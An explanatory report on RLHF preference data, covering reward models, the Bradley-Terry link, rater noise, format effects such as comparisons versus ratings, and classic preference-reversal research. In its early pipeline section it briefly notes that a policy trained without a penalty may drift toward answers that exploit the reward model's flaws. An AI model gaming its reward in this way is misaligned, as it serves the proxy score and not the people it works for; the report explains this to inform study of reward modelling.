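# Separating rater noise from elicitation-format bias in human preference data

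## From human judgments to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models using people's judgments of the models' answers. It suits qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact. Researchers first tried the method on video games and on summarizing text, and it became widely known in 2022 through OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT. People can judge only a tiny fraction of the answers a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model can score any answer, and developers use its scores in place of human judgments.

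Reward models built from different human judgments often disagree about which of two answers is better. Some of this disagreement may come from the raters, who don't always give the same response when they see the same question twice. Some may come from the form of the question, since picking the better of two answers is a different task from giving each a mark out of seven. Some may come from gaps in the judgments collected. These causes have different remedies, and a developer who mistakes one for another can spend a lot of money on the wrong data.

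### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL gave answer A, "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 gave answer B, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking recent sources. The rater preferred B.

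That choice becomes a label made up of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The label leaves out everything else about the judgment, including how sure the rater was and whether the correct name or the courteous reminder decided it. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the other one in the pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that a label can be useful even when both answers are wrong.

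The developer gathers many such labels, takes an existing language model, and replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts this model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In selection, the main model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, often as an example for further training. In reinforcement learning, training changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the main model may drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. Small quirks in the judgments matter for the same reason, since training can produce courteous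 reminders everywhere if raters slightly favor them.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the main model straight from the labels. Standard DPO uses the same formula to link scores to choices, so most questions about the labels still apply.

### The same two answers in four formats

The elicitation format is the form in which raters are asked for a judgment. The table shows A and B judged in four formats. Ranking needs more than two responses, so it adds C, which gives only the name "Cyril Ramaphosa", and D, which refuses to discuss politics. The responses are invented for illustration.

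| Format | Question to the rater | Possible response | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, A or B? | B | One order, with no size of gap and no level |
| Rating, 1–7 | How good is this answer? (one at a time) | A: 2, B: 6 | A level for each answer, from which an order and a gap follow |
| Ranking | Put A, B, C and D in order, best first | C, B, D, A | An order for each of the six pairs, with no gaps |
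| Written critique | What is good or bad about each answer? | "A names a former president. B is right but wordy." | Reasons, with no number, and an order only if someone infers one |

In this example B wins the comparison and comes second in the ranking. The comparison was not mistaken. C simply was not on offer.

Ratings seem to hold the most information per answer, but their meaning depends on how the rater understands the scale. Lambert gives a sample five-point scale whose lowest mark covers answers that are "incorrect or unhelpful", so A would get the lowest mark however politely it was phrased. A scale described in terms of tone might put it in the middle. Two answers can also tie by receiving the same rating, whereas in a comparison they can tie only if the interface lets the rater judge them equal.

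There are many intermediate forms. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert shows a five-step comparison scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. He also shows the eight-step scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Some products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Before training, though, developers usually reduce graded comparisons to pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

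Developers sometimes convert ratings into pairs of chosen and rejected answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. A file of such pairs may therefore not contain any comparisons that a rater made. To learn whether the format mattered, a researcher has to find out what the raters saw, and Lambert remarks that the effect of subtle interface changes is not well studied.

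### From labels to scores

For comparisons, the standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two answers. The probability that a rater prefers B is then

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(B) − s(A))))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability comes to 1/1.22, or 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts: scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

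Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Here the loss for one label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks B adds 0.20 to the loss and a rater who picks A adds 1.70. If 82 of 100 raters pick B, the total loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is about 1.5.

The gap between two scores reflects how the choices split, and a split can have more than one cause. Liu and colleagues describe an extension of the formula that multiplies the score difference by a number β, which stands for the rater's reliability. If the true gap is 1.5 and the raters are careless, with β = 0.5, the formula gives B a 68% chance of winning. It gives the same 68% if the true gap is only 0.75 and the raters are careful, with β = 1. No number of choices on this one pair can distinguish the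 two cases. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the same raters' answers to the same question on another day.

Ratings allow a more direct approach. The reward model predicts the rating itself, and the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − rating)²

If the model predicts 5.2 for B and the rater gave it a 6, the loss is 0.64. When several raters rate the same answer, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the mean of their ratings. Training with this loss makes the model match the level of the ratings as well as the differences between them, so a rater who never rates an answer below 5 pulls every score upward.

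### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability and validity, two concepts from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), help in judging labels of any kind. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it captures what it is supposed to capture. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but their labels are not a valid measure of factual accuracy.

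Chance-corrected agreement is the share of possible agreement beyond luck that two sets of judgments achieve. Cohen's kappa, a common version, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement rates from different formats are not comparable because the rate of chance agreement differs. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs, where chance agreement is 50%, have a kappa of 0.5. If two raters spread their marks evenly over a seven-point scale, chance agreement is only about 14%, and the same 75% gives a kappa of 0.71.

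### Five sources of disagreement

When two reward models disagree about B and C, the cause may be any of the following, or several at once.

- Rater noise is variation in one rater's answers when the same question comes up again in the same format. The rate at which the two answers differ is the repeat disagreement, and it is the baseline for any comparison of formats. If raters change one choice in five with no change of format, then a new format that also changes one choice in five has shown no effect.
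- Rater differences are lasting differences of taste, values or reading of the instructions. One rater likes B's reminder to check recent sources and another finds it padding, and both would answer the same way next week.
- A format effect is a systematic change in the answer caused by the elicitation format. A rater might give B a 6 and C a 5 when each appears alone, yet regularly pick C when they appear together. Such a pair is a reversal: the two judgments name opposite winners, with no tie in either. "Bias" is the right word only where there is a standard to measure against. There is one for who the president is. For how much caution an answer should carry, there may be none.
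- Incomplete data means judgments never collected: pairs not compared, raters not asked, kinds of answer not shown. If no rater ever saw a refusal like D, two reward models can fit every label equally well and still score D very differently.
- Training randomness is the difference between reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training.

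Liu and colleagues write that raters may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and they treat all of these differences as heterogeneity among people. This report needs to distinguish them, because inattention mostly produces noise, while a difference in values is a stable fact about the rater. The survey treats the variation between PRISM's users, for example, as a scientific signal rather than a nuisance.

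Which source dominates decides what a developer should buy. Suppose that a rating format raises the marks of answers like B by half a point, measured against an agreed standard, and that noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of one point. The expected squared error of the average of n independent ratings is then

0.5² + 1²/n

With one rating this is 1.25, with four it is 0.50, and with 25 it is 0.29. It never falls below 0.25, because more labels average out the noise but don't change the format effect. If one team collects ratings and another collects comparisons, and their reward models disagree because of the format, larger datasets will make that disagreement more stable rather than remove it.

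The other sources need different remedies. Asking more people gives a better estimate of average taste, although the average may suit few of them. Gaps in the data can be filled with new pairs or new raters, but not by repeating old questions. A developer can reduce training randomness without new labels by training several reward models on the same data and averaging their scores. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs roughly $500,000, so a developer may have to choose between more labels and different labels.

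Lambert also offers a rule of thumb for choosing between human raters and AI models in that role: human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-made preference data has low noise and high bias. The first half seems to understate human bias. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert warns of a pull toward long answers, flattery and familiar formatting, which are systematic tendencies that extra labels would not remove. Still, the rule captures a real danger, because very consistent labels can be mistaken for good ones.

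### Human judgments among other rewards in 2026

Human preference data is now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use automatically checked rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. For open-ended tasks, they can have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

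NVIDIA still trains its open Nemotron models on human-style preferences where no program can check the answer. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses automatically checked rewards, and a separate RLHF stage follows to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. For the successor model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained specialized teacher models and then combined their skills in a single student. In the first round of that process, 20% of the prompts went to the teacher trained with RLHF, 35% to the teacher of agentic tasks and 25% to the reasoning teacher. In the second round, which targeted chat quality and vision, the RLHF teacher's share rose to 30%. These shares don't measure how much each teacher influenced the final model.

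Anthropic also still uses such judgments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation, and adversarial testing.

Other developers rely on reward models that someone else has built. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new annotation and takes its RLHF scores from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Any noise or format effects in that reward model can pass into every system trained against it. A single reward model can also mix formats. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA rewarded its reward model for predicting both which answer people preferred and how helpful each answer was scored, using two sets of human preference data and a synthetic set on safety.

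Outsiders can rarely trace any of this back to the raters. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

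## Rater noise and how it varies with the format

Rater noise can be measured only by asking the same person the same question more than once. Most preference datasets contain few or no such repeats, so developers usually look at how often different raters agree, which is easier to measure but harder to interpret.

### Asking the same question twice

How often raters change their answers when asked again depends on how long the researcher waits, so a rate of repeat disagreement means little without the interval. After a few minutes, a rater may remember the first answer and repeat it. After a few months, the rater's opinion may have changed. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative English words and phrases are on a nine-point scale. They gave 180 of the terms to the same workers twice,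 at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The second rating was different in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and ratings changed more often after longer intervals.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like assistants that use personal information, measured how often raters repeat their own choices between AI answers. Participants compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

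One would expect that pattern, since close calls should change more often. But with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The overall figure is also imprecise. Even if the 75 pairs were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%. Some of the changed answers may not be reversals, because a rater who moved to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

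Rater noise also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. One point is a large margin on a five-point scale, but similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

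### From agreement to error

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each label has the same probability e of being wrong, independently of any other label. Two labels on a pair agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If agreement is 70%, solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.70 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.18

An agreement rate of 70% therefore implies that about 18% of labels are wrong. The figure is lower than 30% because only one of the two labels is wrong when they differ. Agreement of 80% implies an error rate of 11%, and agreement of 60% implies 28%. These agreement rates are realistic. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of AI answers and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. Its raters could also declare a tie, so the two-option formula fits only roughly.

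The 18% error rate is a minimum. If raters were always right on 40% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 60%, they would still agree on 70% of pairs overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but 30% of their labels would be wrong. If raters do no worse than a coin on any pair, 70% agreement is compatible with any error rate from 18% to 30%. This range also depends on the independence assumption, because raters who share a bias make the same mistakes and still agree.

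The same arithmetic applies when one rater answers a question that has no right answer. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, a score gap of 1.5 meant that B won 82% of the time. A rater who picks B with that probability each time will give the same answer twice only 70% of the time. So a rater with a fairly clear preference can still often give a different answer when asked again.

### Noise and differences between raters

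When the two labels come from different people, the formula can no longer isolate noise. The table gives three populations of raters judging the same pair, each with 70% agreement between raters.

| Noise in each label | Raters with the opposite taste | Agreement between raters | A rater's agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 82% |
| None | 18% | 70% | 100% |

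The populations differ only in the last column, which requires repeats to measure. The first population needs more labels per pair. In the last population, each label already records exactly what the person thinks, so a developer who "cleans" the data by removing minority labels is removing opinions.

Checking raters against an expert has the same weakness, because the expert has tastes too. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that an ideal inspector would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to tell a careful rater from a careless one on three public preference datasets with many close pairs. They recommend inserting duplicates into each rater's work instead. Their argument assumes that careful raters seldom change their minds and do so equally often on easy and close pairs, but they didn't measure either.

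The share of ordinary rater disagreement that is noise probably varies a lot between tasks. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came more from stable tendencies of individual raters, such as how strictly they judged, than from random variation.

### Labels without a preference behind them

So far, noise has meant variation around an opinion that the rater holds. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (ICML 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters sometimes have no such opinion. They start from an old finding in survey research that people answer questions on which they have no view, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They sort labels into four types, each with its own remedy.

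- A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. Developers should drop such labels or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. It carries some information, and a better question might get more.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading what to do. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
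- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled. Developers should train on these.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers some independent support for the second type. In its choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swapped raters' choices, and the raters did not notice.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable labels in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. With 1 meaning identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM. Nobody in PluriHarms had rated the same prompt twice, so they accepted 0.7 there. They counted two scores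 as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates include more than strict repeat disagreement. The search matched prompts, and in more than half of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the prompt or the AI's answer was not identical, so a different score may have been deserved. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a much wider pool at the same similarity threshold, reported in an appendix, 55% of pairs are inconsistent. The 15-point cutoff is about one standard deviation of a rater's own score shifts. If those shifts followed a bell curve around zero, roughly a third of them would exceed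 15 points through ordinary noise alone.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers coded each case for content type, answer quality, score pattern, whether several criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, and then assigned it a category.

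| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a user's statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

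The 57% non-attitude rate in this table applies only to the 44 cases analyzed, not to PRISM labels in general. These cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores. They acknowledge that this selection rules out any estimate of base rates and that their coding was interpretive. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, which they treat as a sign that the categories are meaningful. But this strong link was partly built in, because the coders had used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible.

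Some of the swings may simply be an effect of the other answers shown. PRISM shows people up to four models' answers at once at the start of a conversation. A rater with a perfectly stable opinion of each answer might still give the same greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones.

In PluriHarms, the evidence comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, but 17% of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was worse, and 8% of the paired ratings contradicted that order by more than 15 points. A supplementary survey found similar sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants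 and two pairs of harm prompts.

Two of the equivalent pairs had similar shares of raters whose two ratings differed widely, but the causes may be different. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters differed by more than 30 points, and the average rating fell from 80 to 65 with the second wording, a shift shared by many raters. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% differed by that much, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the individual changes canceled out, as noise would. Without exact repeats, it is impossible to tell how much of the 24% or the 22% would have appeared with identical wording.

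### The 13 points and the flipped majorities

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms shifts mean harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

For this they used another measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than raters above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

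The measure contains no repeated questions, so it can't separate noise from the distinctions a rater draws between prompts. Suppose one rater scores five prompts on a theme between 90 and 100, while another spreads them from 20 to 100 because some seem much worse than others. The second rater looks inconsistent even if they would give the same scores next week. A strict rater's scores on harmful themes also cluster near the top of the scale, which limits how much they can vary. Part of the correlation may therefore be an arithmetic effect of the scale's upper limit, and the rest could reflect a lasting difference between strict and lenient people.

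The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. The overall average lies about midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by roughly 6.6 points rather than 13.

To find the majorities, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted how many called a prompt harmful by scoring it above 50. The appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters were included, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones were. It does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Removing half the raters at random would be a useful control, because small majorities on borderline prompts flip by chance.

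Simple inattention might explain much of this inconsistency, though the paper offers evidence against that explanation. The inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and it varied with the wording and type of content. The researchers also could not predict it from raters' demographics, politics, psychology or behavior, which is evidence against blaming a few identifiable bad workers. These findings rule out the crudest version of the objection, but a rater can pass a check and then skim the next item. People are most likely to skim dull material such as greetings, which is where the supposed non-attitudes cluster. Developers should change the working conditions if raters are skimming, but should stop asking for a preference if raters don't have one.

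Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when quality clearly differs. They leave open whether filtering preference data by consistency would improve a reward model.

### The rater's state

Some variation within a rater may be systematic rather than random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what raters reward, for instance by making emotionally intense, validating answers more attractive. A reward model would then learn an average over the states raters were in when they made their judgments.

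Suppose raters prefer B 82% of the time when rested and 60% when strained, and half the labels come from strained raters. B will then win 71% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry gap will shrink from 1.5 to about 0.9. If the raters' states varied independently around a stable preference, their effects would average out like other noise. If the same kind of strain lasted for months, collecting more labels would not remove its effect. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 raters provide only about as much information as seven independent ones.

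The paper sets out a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but it doesn't measure the effect. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from workers who moderate content or label unsafe material, and it acknowledges that there is less public evidence about people who compare AI answers. Some workers may do both jobs, which is one way strain could carry over into comparisons. If the hypothesis is right, the timing of repeat questions matters, because a rater asked twice during the same bad shift could look entirely consistent.

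### The same judges in three formats

Noise depends on the format as well as on the raters and questions discussed above. The most direct evidence comes from machine translation. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), more than 100 judges took part, and each evaluated 10% of the items twice. They scored translations on five-point scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), ranked whole sentences from best to worst, and ranked highlighted phrases. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) reports the resulting kappas.

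| Format | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking phrases | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Ranking sentences | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Five-point scale for adequacy | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Five-point scale for fluency | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Judges were more consistent with themselves when ranking than when scoring. In every format they agreed with themselves more than with each other, so noise alone cannot explain the disagreement between judges.

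It's less clear that ranking itself made the difference. Graham and colleagues point out that the organizers changed several things at once, including the number and type of scales, and that phrases are shorter than sentences. Self-agreement for sentence ranking also fell in later years of the same workshop, from 0.62 to 0.60 in 2010, 0.56 in 2011 and 0.46 in 2012. This drop within one format is twice the original gap between ranking sentences and scoring them.

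### Comparing against scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran a cleaner test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigning each person a scoring or comparison version. In the scoring version, people entered a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the person had scored higher, counting a tie as half an error.

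| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing (seconds) | Time scoring (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 | 342 |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 | 181 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 | 525 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 | 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 | 134 |
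| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 | 185 |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in all seven tasks, and took less time. However, the times are medians for a whole task, and pairing the items may have reduced the number of answers people had to give, so the times don't show that making one comparison is faster than giving one score.

The advantage of direct comparisons over converted scores varies widely by task. For distances between cities, converted scores did little better than chance, while direct comparisons were right 83% of the time. Of the seven tasks, judging taglines and search results are the most similar to judging AI answers, and their gaps were only 2 and 5 points. Those two tasks had no correct answers, so "error" in those rows means the rate at which people disagreed with each other, which mixes noise with differences in taste. None of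 the seven experiments measured repeat disagreement.

The result still undermines a common argument for ratings, which is that scores contain everything comparisons do and more, because anyone can sort scores into an order afterward. That argument assumes that people compare two items by silently scoring each and checking which number is higher, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. For example, someone looking at two circles side by side can see which is bigger without estimating either area.

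Converting scores into preferences adds error because each score has its own noise. Suppose two answers truly differ by one point and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √2 points and favors the worse answer 24% of the time. If a direct comparison has noise with a standard deviation of one point, it favors the worse answer 16% of the time.

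Fewer errors per judgment do not settle which format is better, since a score can carry more information than a choice between two options. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format recovers the underlying qualities of d items from n judgments. They assumed that a score equals the item's true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c, and that a comparison reports the sign of the true difference plus noise with standard deviation σ_o. For each format they looked at the best squared error per item that any method can guarantee in the worst case:

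scoring: d σ_c² / n

comparing: between 0.0008 κ d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) d σ_o² / n

Here κ depends on how large the differences in quality can be relative to the noise, and it never exceeds 1/4. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so with enough data, a bigger budget doesn't change which format is more accurate. Comparing gives the smaller error if its noise is low enough.

The theorem's bounds are too wide to be a useful guide to how low σ_o must be. Comparing is guaranteed to win only when σ_c is at least 8.9 times σ_o, and scoring only when σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Almost any real task will fall in between. A standard large-sample approximation is more helpful. For many items of nearly equal quality, comparing wins when σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. A person who compared two items by silently scoring both would have a σ_o of 1.41 times σ_c, which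 is above that threshold, so comparing is the better choice only if people do it more accurately than that.

The paper's advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and estimate the noise in each before choosing. For AI answers, this works on factual questions but not on matters of taste, which have no known answers. The model's assumption that everyone perceives the same underlying quality is also doubtful for matters of taste.

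### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between comparing pairs and ranking a long list. The rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the rater picks B as best and A as worst out of A, B, C and D, those two choices give the order of every pair except C and D, which is five of the six. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

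Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with the nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same number of judgments for each. They measured split-half reliability by dividing the judgments into two random halves, calculating scores from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% of the judgments that ratings needed. On positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

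Split-half reliability describes pooled scores and is a poor guide to the noise in any single label, because averaging hides much of it. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, shows that labels with a reliability of 0.4 reach 0.97 when 50 are averaged. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, which are compatible with raters who often contradict themselves. It warns that these figures do not set a ceiling on human performance.

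That limits what the word study shows about noise. The study measured repeat disagreement for ratings, the 37% above, but gives no matching figure for best-worst scaling. It also counted one best-worst judgment as equal to one rating, although a best-worst judgment involves reading four items and making two choices. The extra effort is small when the items are single words, but it could be considerable with four long AI answers, and raters might start to skim.

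Ordinary agreement rates would not fill the gap. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that raters will disagree about which of two nearly equal items is best, and that this disagreement is useful because it gives the items similar scores. A method can therefore have modest agreement on individual choices and still produce a very stable scale.

Some rating interfaces are also noisier than others. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared several interfaces for rating the sentiment of reviews and found that a single slider and a single scale of ordered categories gave the most consistent results. Interfaces that asked for two ratings per review were slower and less reliable. A study that finds ratings noisier than comparisons may therefore only have used a poor rating interface.

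*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) measured self-agreement by format for AI answers. Fifteen professional raters worked in three groups of five, each using one format, and judged a tenth of the examples again after a week. Self-agreement was 0.73 for binary choices, 0.76 for a five-point scale and 0.84 for a pair of sliders on which raters showed how much they supported and opposed each answer. Binary choices were the least consistent, which reverses the order found in machine translation. But with only five people per format, one unusually careful rater could move a group's average by several points. The paper also doesn't explain how it scored consistency on such different scales, which matters because near-matches are possible with sliders but not with binary choices.

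## Why people answer differently when the question changes form

Even a rater with no noise might favor one answer in a comparison and the other in ratings. Decision researchers have studied such shifts since the 1960s, mostly with gambles, consumer products and job candidates. They have found several mechanisms that cause the shifts, most of which could plausibly affect judgments of AI answers too.

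### Procedure invariance and the Las Vegas bets

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same order. Slovic illustrates it with weighing in *The Construction of Preference*. To find the heavier of two objects, someone can put them on a pan balance, or weigh each one separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings. Both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options resembles using the pan balance, and pricing or rating each one resembles using the sliding scale, but these two ways of asking for a preference often give different orders.

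Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein saw the first signs of this in 1968. When people chose between gambles or rated how attractive they were, the chances of winning and losing mattered most. When people set buying or selling prices, the sums of money mattered most. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they could therefore design pairs of bets that people would choose one way and price the other way. One of their tests took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with pairs like this one:

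- The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets were worth nine chips on average. Players first chose a bet, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, which is a reversal as defined earlier.

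The two percentages are almost identical, so on this pair the prices were almost useless for predicting which bet a player would choose. A researcher who had only the prices would conclude that nearly everyone preferred the long shot, even though the choices were evenly split.

People who answer this way can lose money. Suppose a player prices the long shot at $4 and the safe bet at $2, but prefers the safe bet in a direct choice. If those prices are what the bets are worth to the player, an experimenter can sell them the long shot for $4, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $2. The player has lost $2 without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that an experimenter could repeat these trades indefinitely with people who stuck to their answers, as some did.

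In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 objections to it and designed a study to address them. They added special incentives, let people declare the bets equal, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the study in case people behaved oddly for psychologists. The reversals remained. Later researchers raised the payoffs or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, and still found many reversals. Some of these reversals may be noise, but a study has to be designed specifically to test for that.

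Two teams finally eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ordinary labeling work has little of this. A rater whose scores contradict their comparisons will probably never find out, and faces no penalty.

### Contingent weighting and the prominence effect

In a 1975 experiment, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until both seemed equally good. Each option had two features, such as a baseball player's batting average and number of home runs. In a later session, the same people chose between these matched options. They tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, rather than splitting evenly as one would expect.

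Tversky, Sattath and Slovic turned this result into a general theory in 1988. They proposed that the weight people give each feature depends on the form of the question, and called this contingent weighting. In a matching task, people fill in a number that makes two options equally good. The theory's main prediction, the prominence effect, is that the most important feature counts for more when people choose than when they match. They treated ratings and prices as kinds of matching because these also require a quantity.

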